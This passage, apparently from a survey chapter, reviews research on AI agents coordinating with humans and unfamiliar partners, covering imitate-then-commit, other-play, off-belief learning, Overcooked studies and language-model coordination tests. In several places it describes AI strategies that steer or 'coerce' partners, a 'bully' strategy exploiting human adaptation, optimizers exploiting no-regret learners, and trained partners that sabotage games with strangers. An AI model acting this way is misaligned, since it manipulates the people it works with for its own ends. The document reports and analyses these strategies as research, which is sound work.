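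So an AI that knows only that the population is socially intelligent has no guarantee of zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an unknown partner at the first meeting without joint training or prior communication. In Bandyopadhyay's thesis, the worst-case regret is about 1 − 1/N per round with N actions, or 0.9 with ten.

The thesis illustrates the problem with a factory that buys new robots to work beside old ones, whose maker has gone out of business and left no documentation. The old robots freeze whenever they see a new one, even after engineers make the two kinds look identical. The engineers eventually notice that the old robots blink small lights at each other, each in a pattern that depends on the other's. Copying these patterns indefinitely would take an impractical amount of data. But the supply contract required the old robots to keep 99% of their best performance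 through common failures, including broken lights. So the engineers only have to run the tests longer, until the old robots infer that their partners' lights have failed and start working again.

The blinking is the secret code, and the contract has the same effect as consistency. The ending is happy partly because all the robots have the same job. If the new robots also had to find out what each old robot needed from them, waiting might not be enough.

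### Learning by watching

Loftin and colleagues therefore let the AI first observe the population through a dataset of K episodes. In each episode, two randomly chosen members play a full relationship of T rounds, and the dataset includes every move and both members' types. The AI then meets a new member, whose type it has to work out.

They judge the AI by how well its partner does. In the game that the two types create, let v be the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium that is worst for the partner. If the AI plays aₜ and the partner plays bₜ in round t, the AI's altruistic regret is

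Σₜ [ v − G(bₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

where G(bₜ, aₜ; θ) is what a partner of type θ actually earns in that round. The AI's own payoff doesn't appear in the formula. Loftin and colleagues expect that, in practical cooperative tasks, an outcome that is good for the partner will usually be good for the AI too.

Altruistic regret requires less generosity than its name suggests, because v comes from the partner's worst acceptable equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so an AI that always defects against a defecting partner has no altruistic regret.

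Both conditions in the definition of a socially intelligent population, consistency and compatibility, are necessary. Without compatibility, even unlimited data may not help. In the game where each player's payoff depends only on the other player's action, suppose that every member always plays B, whatever its type. The members are perfectly consistent, since no other move would have earned more. But the AI can't learn its partner's type from these moves, so it still has to guess which action its partner prefers. Half its guesses are wrong, and its altruistic regret averages 1 per round.

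Without consistency, members can punish a mistake indefinitely. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct a game in which one action gives a player a payoff of 0 and every other action gives 1, whatever the partner does. For the first k − 1 rounds, each member plays a nearly random sequence of the actions worth 1, which serves as a challenge. In round k, the other player must give the one correct response to that challenge. If it doesn't, the member plays the action worth 0 until the end of the game. Consistency would forbid this because it lowers the member's own payoff.

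The AI can learn the correct responses only from challenges that appear in its data. Its expected altruistic regret is at least

((T − k)/e) · ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · min{ ½, ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(2K + 1) }

where e ≈ 2.718. With three actions and k = 21, there are 2²⁰ possible challenges, or about a million. Until the dataset has about that many episodes, the AI's regret is at least 9% of the highest possible payoff in each round that remains after the challenge. Each extra round of challenge doubles the number of episodes needed to get below this level.

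A population that meets both conditions can still use a code, and the number of episodes the AI needs can grow exponentially with the code's length. But in the construction Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use to prove this, the code can take up only about εT rounds, where T is the number of rounds and ε is the tolerance per round. With 1,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about ten rounds. Without consistency, a code could run for hundreds of rounds, and no realistic dataset would cover it.

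### Imitate, then commit

If members identify themselves early and forgive mistakes, an AI doesn't have to imitate them for the whole relationship. Loftin and colleagues propose a method called imitate-then-commit. The AI imitates a member for the first m rounds, long enough for the pair to reach a good outcome, then keeps its own behaviour fixed and relies on the partner to adapt.

1. Compute an imitation strategy from the dataset. For each history that appears there, choose actions as often as members chose them at that point. For any other history, choose at random.
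2. Play this strategy for m rounds and record both players' moves.
3. Pick one of these m rounds at random and note what the partner did in it. Then look at every recorded round in which the partner made that move, and count how often the AI played each of its own actions.
4. For all remaining rounds, draw actions with those frequencies, whatever the partner does.

The third step is easiest to follow in Chicken, where a player who dares while the other yields gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose members of the population take turns daring, so each averages 2.5. After 20 rounds of successful imitation, the record contains ten rounds in which the partner dared while the AI yielded, and ten in which the roles were reversed. The AI's random pick is therefore equally likely to be always yielding or always daring. The partner's best reply is to dare in the first case, which gets it 4, and to yield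 in the second, which gets it 1. On average the partner gets 2.5, the same as from taking turns.

This works in general. Let z_j be the share of recorded rounds in which the partner played j, and x_j the frequencies of the AI's actions in those rounds. If the AI commits to x_j, the partner could keep playing j and earn what it averaged in those rounds, so its best reply must earn at least as much. Averaging over all j with weights z_j shows that a partner who replies optimally can expect at least what it averaged during the imitation.

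The guarantee requires the population to be both compatible and consistent. Compatibility makes the first m rounds good for the partner, provided that the AI imitates accurately and that members reach a good outcome within m rounds. Consistency then ensures that the partner replies nearly optimally to the AI's commitment. But consistency applies to the relationship as a whole, so a partner that did better during the imitation than any single action would have done can reply poorly in some later rounds and still be consistent. The resulting loss is at most one point per round of imitation, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it matters little if m is small compared with T.

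The bound of Loftin and colleagues on the AI's average altruistic regret per round is

2δ + δ(K) + ( 2(T − m)/T + 1 ) ε

where δ and ε are the population's own failure probability and tolerance. The term δ(K) is the imitation error. It limits how much the probability of any event in the first m rounds can differ between the AI with a member and two members together. Apart from a cap at m, it is

δ(K) = N^(2(m+1)) · |Θ| · m² · ln K / K

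where |Θ| is the number of types. The exponent comes from the number of possible histories. With N actions each, two players can produce N² different rounds, so each extra round of imitation multiplies the number of histories by N².

Take the smallest interesting case, with two actions, two types and a target imitation error of 0.1.

| Rounds imitated (m) | Episodes that suffice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 10⁵ |
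| 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁶⁸ |

If a relationship lasts 100 rounds, imitating all of it requires the amount of data in the last row, while imitate-then-commit might need only the amount in an earlier row. This saving is the main result. But 600,000 complete working relationships is a lot of data for three rounds of a game with two actions, and no hospital or company could record 10¹⁸.

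These numbers of episodes are sufficient but not necessary. The formula assumes that the AI learns how members behave after each possible history separately, without drawing on how they behave after similar ones. Real colleagues produce only a small fraction of the possible histories, and a modern learning system would generalise between them, so it might need far less data, although the proof doesn't guarantee this.

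The 2025 conference version by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues gives a smaller imitation error, with m in place of m² and no factor for the number of types. This would reduce the number of episodes required to about 90,000 for three rounds and 3 × 10¹⁶ for 20. However, the proof of this formula in Bandyopadhyay's thesis ends with an expression that still contains m² and the number of types, so the larger numbers are safer to use.

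These numbers leave out a trade-off in choosing m. A shorter imitation phase keeps the dataset manageable but weakens the guarantee. If members spend one round signalling, they may earn nothing in that round. Over three rounds, this can reduce a member's average payoff by a third of the highest possible payoff, which makes ε about 0.33. Over 20 rounds, the loss is a twentieth, or 0.05. Even with ε and δ both at 0.05 and an imitation error of 0.1, the bound is about 0.35 per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

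### Steering a partner by commitment

After the imitation phase, the AI no longer responds to its partner's actions. Loftin and colleagues write that it tries to "coerce" the human partner into playing a strategy that keeps altruistic regret low. The partner can choose any action, but the AI has fixed the reward for each one, and a consistent partner will move towards the action with the highest reward.

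The guarantee for the partner is an average over the AI's random choice in step 3. In Chicken, half of the partners would always dare and earn 4, while the other half would always yield and earn 1, which is less than the 2.5 per round they would get from a fair arrangement. The altruistic objective doesn't count this as a failure, because the equilibrium that is worst for the partner also gives the partner 1. An AI that always dares against a yielding partner therefore has no altruistic regret. The partner's protection in this game comes from the way the AI chooses its commitment, which is fairer than the objective requires.

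The commit step comes from research on exploiting learning algorithms. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a player, the optimizer, who knows that the other player uses a no-regret algorithm but not which one. It shows that the optimizer can secure at least the Stackelberg value per round by playing one fixed strategy throughout. The Stackelberg value is what a player would get by publicly committing to a strategy before the other player chose a best reply. In Chicken, a player who commits to daring gets 4, because the other player's best reply is to yield.

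Keeping its type private doesn't protect a learner from this. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved a similar guarantee for an optimizer who doesn't know the learner's type, such as a seller who doesn't know what an item is worth to the buyer. They also note that the Stackelberg value is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, so it is better for an optimizer to face a learner than another optimizer.

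An optimizer can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value. Many no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, which means that they favour whichever actions have the best average against the other player's record so far. Like fictitious play, they react slowly when the other player changes its behaviour after a long run of consistent play, so the optimizer can train the learner to favour an action and then profit until it adapts. As *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains, a profitable plan may lead the learner into situations that a fixed commitment would never produce. Deng and colleagues found games where such a plan beats the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round, though only when the learner has at least three actions.

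Learners can protect themselves against this extra loss by having no swap regret, which means they could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. This limits the optimizer to roughly its Stackelberg value. But the definition of a socially intelligent population requires only low external regret, a weaker standard, so its members may lack this protection. And in Chicken, the learner gets the smaller payoff even when the optimizer gets only its Stackelberg value.

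The objective matters because an AI could use the same observations and the same kind of commitment to serve its own interests. Bandyopadhyay's thesis also describes a "bully" strategy, which exploits the human partner's ability to adapt, and measures the AI's success by its own payoff. Coercion regret is the gap between the payoff the AI can guarantee itself and the payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known the population's strategy perfectly. Manipulator regret compares the AI with the best strategy that can do anything for a set number of rounds and must then commit. In discussing how to train language models through cooperative games, the thesis also warns that a wrong definition of alignment could lead to manipulative behaviour.

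Both versions can begin with the same imitation phase, in which partners reveal their types because the AI behaves like one of them. A partner therefore can't tell at that stage whether the AI will use the information for the partner's benefit or for its own.

The two-player setting is another limit. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee that holds for any number of learners. Imitate-then-commit has no proof for groups, so an assistant that serves a whole team couldn't rely on everyone settling into replies that suit them.

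A lasting commitment also assumes that the partner's type doesn't change. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues list mental focus under pressure among the differences between surgeons that a type might capture, but a surgeon's focus can change within a day. An AI that had committed to a fast pace would keep it up even after its partner got tired. It could avoid this by starting over periodically, but the proof doesn't cover that.

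### Conversational assistants

Çelikok and colleagues apply the same theory to assistants based on language models. In their story, the team lead eventually stops using her inconsiderate assistant. They note that language models learn mostly from short interactions and argue that directly imitating human conversation may be the wrong training objective for an assistant that has to sustain a long relationship.

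Their alternative is imitate-then-commit with the bound from the 2024 preprint. The method suits the available data in one respect, because the imitation strategy uses only the first m rounds of each relationship, and recordings of new colleagues' first few exchanges would be enough. But the number of possible actions is a serious obstacle. Even if we sorted everything an assistant might say into ten kinds of message, imitating three exchanges between two types of people would require about 5 × 10¹¹ recorded relationships under the formula. The recordings would also have to be labelled with each person's preferences.

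Çelikok and colleagues present only theory. They acknowledge that a person's safe response to a disappointing assistant may be to stop using it permanently. A trial with real users is needed to show whether people adapt to an assistant that commits to one way of working or abandon it, as the team lead did.

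## How independently built agents find shared conventions

An AI that learns a population's conventions only by watching needs an enormous amount of data, because the conventions could be almost anything. Research on zero-shot coordination more hopefully assumes that the partner's designers also prepared it to work with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several firms whose self-driving cars meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms can't agree beforehand on what each car will do in each situation, but they could agree on a general method for training their cars. That method must produce cars that work together without having been trained together.

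Researchers mostly study this problem in games where both players receive the same reward. Neither player can gain by misleading the other, so failures come from either poor play or clashing conventions.

### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

In self-play, a learning algorithm controls both players and repeats whatever raised the reward. This produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. In a cooperative game, it can also produce arbitrary conventions that separately trained agents may not share. Suppose two simulated cars learn to pass each other on a road with no rule about sides. Early in training, both happen to keep left slightly more often than right, and the algorithm reinforces this until they always keep left. A second training run starts from different random numbers and settles on the right. Cars from the same run pass each other safely, but a car from one run will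 hit a car from the other.

A self-play score can't reveal this problem, because it pairs an agent with a copy of itself or with its training partners. Cross-play pairs agents developed independently. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average reward when the first player follows strategy π¹ and the second follows π². If training runs i and j each produce a strategy for both roles, their cross-play score is

½ [ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

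The difference can be very large in Hanabi, a card game that has become a standard test. Two players try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other's hand but not their own. A player can spend one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

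Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the best self-play method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

### Nine equal levers and an odd one

A much smaller game shows what a better method would have to do. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels that both players can see, so nothing distinguishes the nine from each other.

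A player who wants the full reward can only choose among the nine levers at random. The chance of matching a partner who does the same is 1/9, so the average reward is about 0.11. The odd lever gives only 0.9, but both players can identify it, so they can get that reward every time. Players trained together through self-play avoid this lever because they can always agree on one that gives 1.

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, changes the training objective. It looks for the strategy that does best when the partner's half has been through a random relabelling:

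maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Suppose an agent picks the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine. Relabelling doesn't affect the odd lever, but it scatters the partner's other choices evenly over the nine. The expected reward is therefore

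0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1. Agents trained with other-play chose the odd lever, both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so each player saw them shuffled differently during training. This kept agents from giving a hint about red a private meaning that a hint about blue lacked. The average cross-play score, which measures how well independently trained agents play together, rose from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable, the score reached 22.07, compared with 17.65 for prediction practice without the shuffling.

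Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A good cross-play score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people when the agents tested are nearly identical.

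Other-play requires the designer to list the game's symmetries, which is easy for coloured cards and much harder for city traffic. It also doesn't prevent some private codes. For example, some agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean one particular move, and this rule still works when the colours are shuffled.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play doesn't reliably choose between incompatible strategies that are equally good by its measure. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved the resulting method optimal for the problem as formally stated. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem didn't capture the original aim.

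### Reading actions literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a different approach, which doesn't need a list of symmetries. Their example is a game known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. Alice moves first and has these options:

- end the game for a joint reward of 1
- turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, at no cost
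- remove the wall at a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the animal

Bob can then guess, earning 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and collect 0.5.

If the two have agreed that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time. They could just as well have agreed that it means dog, so strangers who use the light will guess right about half the time and earn 0 on average. Removing the wall needs no agreement and guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

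In off-belief learning, an agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed strategy π₀ had chosen every action. It assumes that from now on both players will follow the new strategy, π₁. The value it assigns to an action a after observing a history h is

Q(a | h) = average, over hidden states s drawn from B₀(s | h), of the reward from taking a in s and then following π₁

where B₀ is what an observer would believe about the hidden state if π₀ had produced the history.

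If π₀ is completely random, an Alice who follows it turns on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light and takes the 0.5. Alice can predict this, so she values using the light at 0.5, ending the game at 1, and removing the wall at 5. All ten agents that Hu and colleagues trained this way removed the wall, and they scored 5 both with copies of themselves and with one another.

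Alice shouldn't assume that Bob will also act randomly in future, because he would then waste the information even if he could see the animal, and her best reply would be to take the payoff of 1 and end the game. Off-belief learning lets her discount what past actions might have meant and still count on a competent partner.

The method has one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Because π₀ determines all beliefs about the past, the agent can work out its moves backward from the last one. In self-play, however, the meaning of a signal depends on the strategy, and the strategy depends on the meaning of the signal, so several solutions can be consistent.

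Reading every action literally wastes information, so Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure, using each finished strategy as the next π₀. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) explains that the first level reads actions only for their literal content, and that each later level may infer more from them. For instance, a second-level agent that sees its partner avoid an apparently good move will infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

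In Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.85 in cross-play without any conventions, and fourth-level agents averaged 23.76. The fourth-level agents also scored 16.76 when paired with a bot that imitated recorded human games, compared with 8.55 for other-play.

The method depends on a simulator that, during training, repeatedly replaces the hidden cards with others that fit what the player has seen and plays on from there. Programmers can easily do this for a card game, but not for a street or an office. The agents also can't develop a new convention during a game, though people often do. If Alice and Bob played Cat and Dog ten times, a first-level Bob would still treat the light as meaningless in the last round.

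### Practising with many partners

Other researchers focused on the partners an agent trains with. They often used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this version and tried learning from human data. The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. A second model, trained on separate recordings, stood in for a new human partner. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but drastically worse with the stand-in. Learning from recordings requires people who are willing to provide enough of them and who resemble the agent's future partners.

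In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) used a method called fictitious co-play, which doesn't need recordings of human play. They trained several self-play agents separately and saved copies at various stages, including early copies that played like beginners. Then they trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole collection. When paired with unfamiliar agents or people, it scored higher than agents trained by self-play or on human data. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

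This works only if the collection covers the partners an agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Self-play agents all learn to make onion soup, so the collection contains only onion cooks. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably start a tomato soup, which an agent trained with that collection then spoils. The paper recommends adding partners with varied preferences, including preferences that lower the official score.

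*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) sought variety directly by training each new partner to do badly with the existing ones. The new partner might learn to sabotage the game whenever it detects a stranger, so the method adds training to prevent this. In the paper's Overcooked study with people, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the average score of 3.25 that participants achieved with an expert human. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a model to generate new partners based on simulated players, human players or both.

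Overcooked turned out to be a poor test of whether agents can handle partners with different conventions, so success in it is weaker evidence than it had seemed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that most failures with strangers came from agents reaching situations they had never seen in training. Training with varied partners helps prevent those failures even if the partners all use the same conventions. Differing conventions still play some part in Overcooked, since the 2023 study of diverse conventions had found that people use several in the game.

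### Overcooked V2 today

Gessler and colleagues built a harder version, Overcooked V2, in which the recipe changes at random and some players can't see it. Delivering a correct soup earns 20 points and delivering a wrong one loses 20. The game has two layouts for each of three challenges. In the demonstration layouts, a player can infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot. In the button layouts, a player can give up 5 points to display the recipe. In the protocol layouts, the players have to invent a code during the game and use the results of their deliveries to correct it.

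The older methods do badly here. Each cell in the table gives the average self-play score, then the average cross-play score. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) measured the last row and took the others from Gessler and colleagues.

| Method | Demo, simple | Demo, wide | Button, simple | Button, ring | Protocol, simple | Protocol, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
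| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 164 / −12 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −9 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 / 1 | 45 / 13 | 64 / 46 | 86 / 6 | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| Generated partners | 4 / 4 | 13 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 23 / 17 | 4 / 7 | 24 / 10 |

The first two methods produce agents that cook well but misread each other. Agents trained with fictitious co-play or generated partners cook poorly even with copies of themselves. The comparison includes no score for off-belief learning or for agents trained on human games.

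### When every convention seems natural

Large language models could in principle skip this training. They can read a game's rules, and they share much knowledge with each other and with people. People often use such shared knowledge to coordinate. For example, two people who lose each other in New York may both think of the same famous meeting place.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested how language models coordinate with independently developed partners in nine small games, including Cat and Dog. Some models chose each move during play, while others wrote a complete program for both players in one attempt. The instructions described the partner as an independently developed agent and asked for the best possible score with such partners.

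Few of the models that chose moves directly took the safe 5 in Cat and Dog. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that an action such as turning on the light usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 saw the light and reasoned that by "natural convention" it meant dog, as a kind of warning. It didn't consider declining to guess.

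If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability q, using the light has an expected payoff of 10q − 10(1 − q), which exceeds the 5 from removing the wall only when q > 0.75. The models had no grounds for such confidence. Several of them, playing Alice, turned on the light for both animals, so Bob could not tell the animals apart by the light under any code.

Models also couldn't reliably predict their own habits. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the model removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. But it turned on the light for either animal, so even a copy couldn't have learned anything from the light.

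Programs written by five models did no better, averaging 9.75 points in self-play and −0.51 with programs written by other models. Many paired the animals and the light settings in order, with cat before dog. But some put "on" first, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so put "off" first. Alphabetical order can fail even when everyone uses it, because it depends on the language. In German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

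Newer models gave mixed results. At the highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in only 11%. Some much smaller models, such as Qwen3-14B, had chosen the wall almost every time.

Shared knowledge helped when it suggested a single answer. In a card game with a safe reward of 8 and two equally good codes worth 10, most programs settled on the same alphabetical code and averaged 9.53 when paired with programs from other models. But shared knowledge could also distract. In another game, players could coordinate on the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the highest reward.

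### Agreeing on a principle

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in their agents' instructions. The text contains general principles rather than codes for particular games. Under their handwritten version, agents should reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. An agent should look for another plan if a different signal could have worked equally well, or if two players in the same position could have swapped roles. An automated search found a shorter version, under which agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have.

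With the handwritten text, models that chose their own moves solved Cat and Dog. Every game in all 16 pairings of four models from different companies ended with the safe score of 5. Scores for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

The text also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can try a code, see whether it worked, and keep it or change it. Without the text, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 points when playing with a copy of itself. With the text, the pair chose the safe option in every round and earned 50. Hayler and colleagues consider this caution better than relying on a brittle convention, and 16% of GPT-5.2's games without the text ended below the safe score.

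But two cautious agents can also get stuck. In one video, two Waymo self-driving cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other through. Something similar happened in a game where two players have to cross a fragile bridge one at a time. The handwritten text stopped one model's agents from collapsing the bridge, but they more often failed to cross in a reasonable time because each waited for the other.

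### Coding agents that test their own work

Chirra and colleagues, from the same Oxford research group, reported much better results later that November. They gave newer models programmers' coding tools and a written description of each game. The models could write a program for both players, run it, study the results and revise it for up to two hours. They had no internet access and couldn't read the simulator's code.

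The models had to write programs that would score highly when playing with independently written programs, but they could test their work only in self-play. Each of six runs started from scratch with differently worded instructions, and the finished programs played without further help from the model.

Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached average cross-play scores of 191 and 211 on the two demonstration layouts of Overcooked V2, 137 and 150 on the button layouts, and 155 and 177 on the protocol layouts. Those written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218. Fictitious co-play had scored between 1 and 46. Programs written by different models also worked together, and on every layout these mixed teams scored higher than teams of agents built with a single older method.

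The programs for the protocol layouts contain explicit rules for establishing shared signals with a stranger. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the player who knows the recipe places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds. The player reuses markers that worked, tries another if the cook does nothing, and starts over if the cook begins to respond differently. If the marker changes halfway through a dish, the cook treats the change as a correction. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing.

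Results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players have to work out what a partner knows from how the partner moves face-down cards. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with earlier scores of 4.8 for other-play and 2.8 for fourth-level off-belief learning. With nine cards and imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample of 25 games. With sixteen cards, both models scored 8.0, while a standard self-play method scored 0.

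Hanabi was harder for the two models' programs, which averaged about 19.5 in cross-play, well below the 23.76 of off-belief learning. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because it is difficult to write code that updates beliefs over a long history of hints.

The ranking changed when the agents played with an outside partner, the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a published set of conventions that human players use. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Off-belief agents scored only 5.19 with it, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87, and 20.25 when the model had read the conventions. A self-play method that encourages varied moves had the best cross-play score, 24.43, but scored only 4.41 with the bot, which shows that agents can coordinate almost perfectly with others from the same method and still play very poorly with an outside partner.

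Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play while also rewarding it for matching the moves of a program that followed the published conventions. With GPT-6 Astra's programs as the guide, the network averaged 24.14 in cross-play, 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot and 21.75 with bots trained on human games. The last two scores were the highest with each kind of outside partner.

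The models' training data may have included descriptions of these games. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, but Claude Fable 5.1 named them all. Memorised solutions can't explain GPT-6 Astra's results on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves, where it scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, against 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play training.

Models from different companies may still benefit from broader shared knowledge, because they learn from much of the same text. People who cooperate with strangers also rely on a common culture, so this advantage is legitimate. But it means the programs were less foreign to each other than agents from an isolated population would be.

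### Why the two studies differ

Better models explain part of the difference. When GPT-6 Astra had to write its program in one attempt, as in the earlier study, it still beat the best older method in nine of ten game settings.

Revision is also part of the explanation, as revised programs did better than one-attempt programs in 25 of 30 comparisons across models and games. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's cross-play score on the wide protocol layout rose from 101 to 202.

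The tasks also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, rarely spent 5 points to remove the wall in Cat and Dog, yet its programs scored 129 and 133 on the button layouts of Overcooked V2, where spending 5 points to display the recipe serves the same purpose. In Overcooked, 5 points is a small part of the total, and a coding agent can see in trial games whether the button helps. In Cat and Dog, those 5 points are half the reward for a correct guess, and there is no second round to correct a misunderstanding. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their coding agents on Cat and Dog, so the agents' success in Overcooked doesn't show that newer models have overcome that failure.

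Greater ability doesn't automatically make an agent a better partner. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. These models were better at inventing private conventions as well as at avoiding them. As models improve, a developer who rewards an agent only for working well with its own copies may therefore get one that works less well with everyone else.

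Neither study included live human partners, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people. Both studies use only games with a shared reward, so they don't test what happens when players' interests conflict. In Overcooked V2, a cook can take a changed marker as an honest correction because both players lose the same 20 points for a wrong soup. If the player who knows the recipe earned more from the wrong soup, the cook could understand the marker perfectly and still be misled.

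## Reciprocity and bargaining when interests conflict

Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players will probably meet again. A player who defects gains a point now but may lose more later, when the partner stops cooperating. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. Tit-for-tat fails the consistency test, but that test ignores how a partner reacts, and the case for tit-for-tat depends on those reactions.

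### When defection stops paying

Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner can expect

2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w)

A player who always defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round:

3 + w + w² + … = 3 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − w leaves 2 for the cooperator and 3 − 2w for the defector, so defecting gains nothing once w is at least 1/2. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates, so it helps only if 2w is less than 1. Because tit-for-tat remembers a single round, no more complicated plan does better. At w = 1/2, the average relationship lasts only two rounds.

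This calculation assumes that the player knows it faces tit-for-tat. With an unknown partner, it has to weigh the chance of meeting a reciprocator against the chance of meeting a defector. Here is what each strategy earns over ten rounds:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 10 |

Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat earns 8 points more than always defecting when the partner is a reciprocator, and 1 point less when the partner is a defector. If a share p of the population reciprocates and the rest defect, tit-for-tat is better when 8p > 1 − p, or p > 1/9. With n rounds the threshold is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three rounds and about 1% for a hundred.

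If both players know that the tenth round is the last, cooperation unravels backward from it, as in the earlier model with a fixed number of rounds. A relationship with w = 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average and produces the same four totals, but it has no known last round for the players to exploit.

When the share of reciprocators is below the threshold, defection is the better choice, so a lone reciprocator among defectors has no reason to keep reciprocating. Two populations with the same payoffs can therefore settle into different habits, one cooperating and the other defecting. A newcomer needs at least a rough idea of which population it has joined, though in a long relationship it risks little by trying cooperation first.

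### Mistakes and forgiveness

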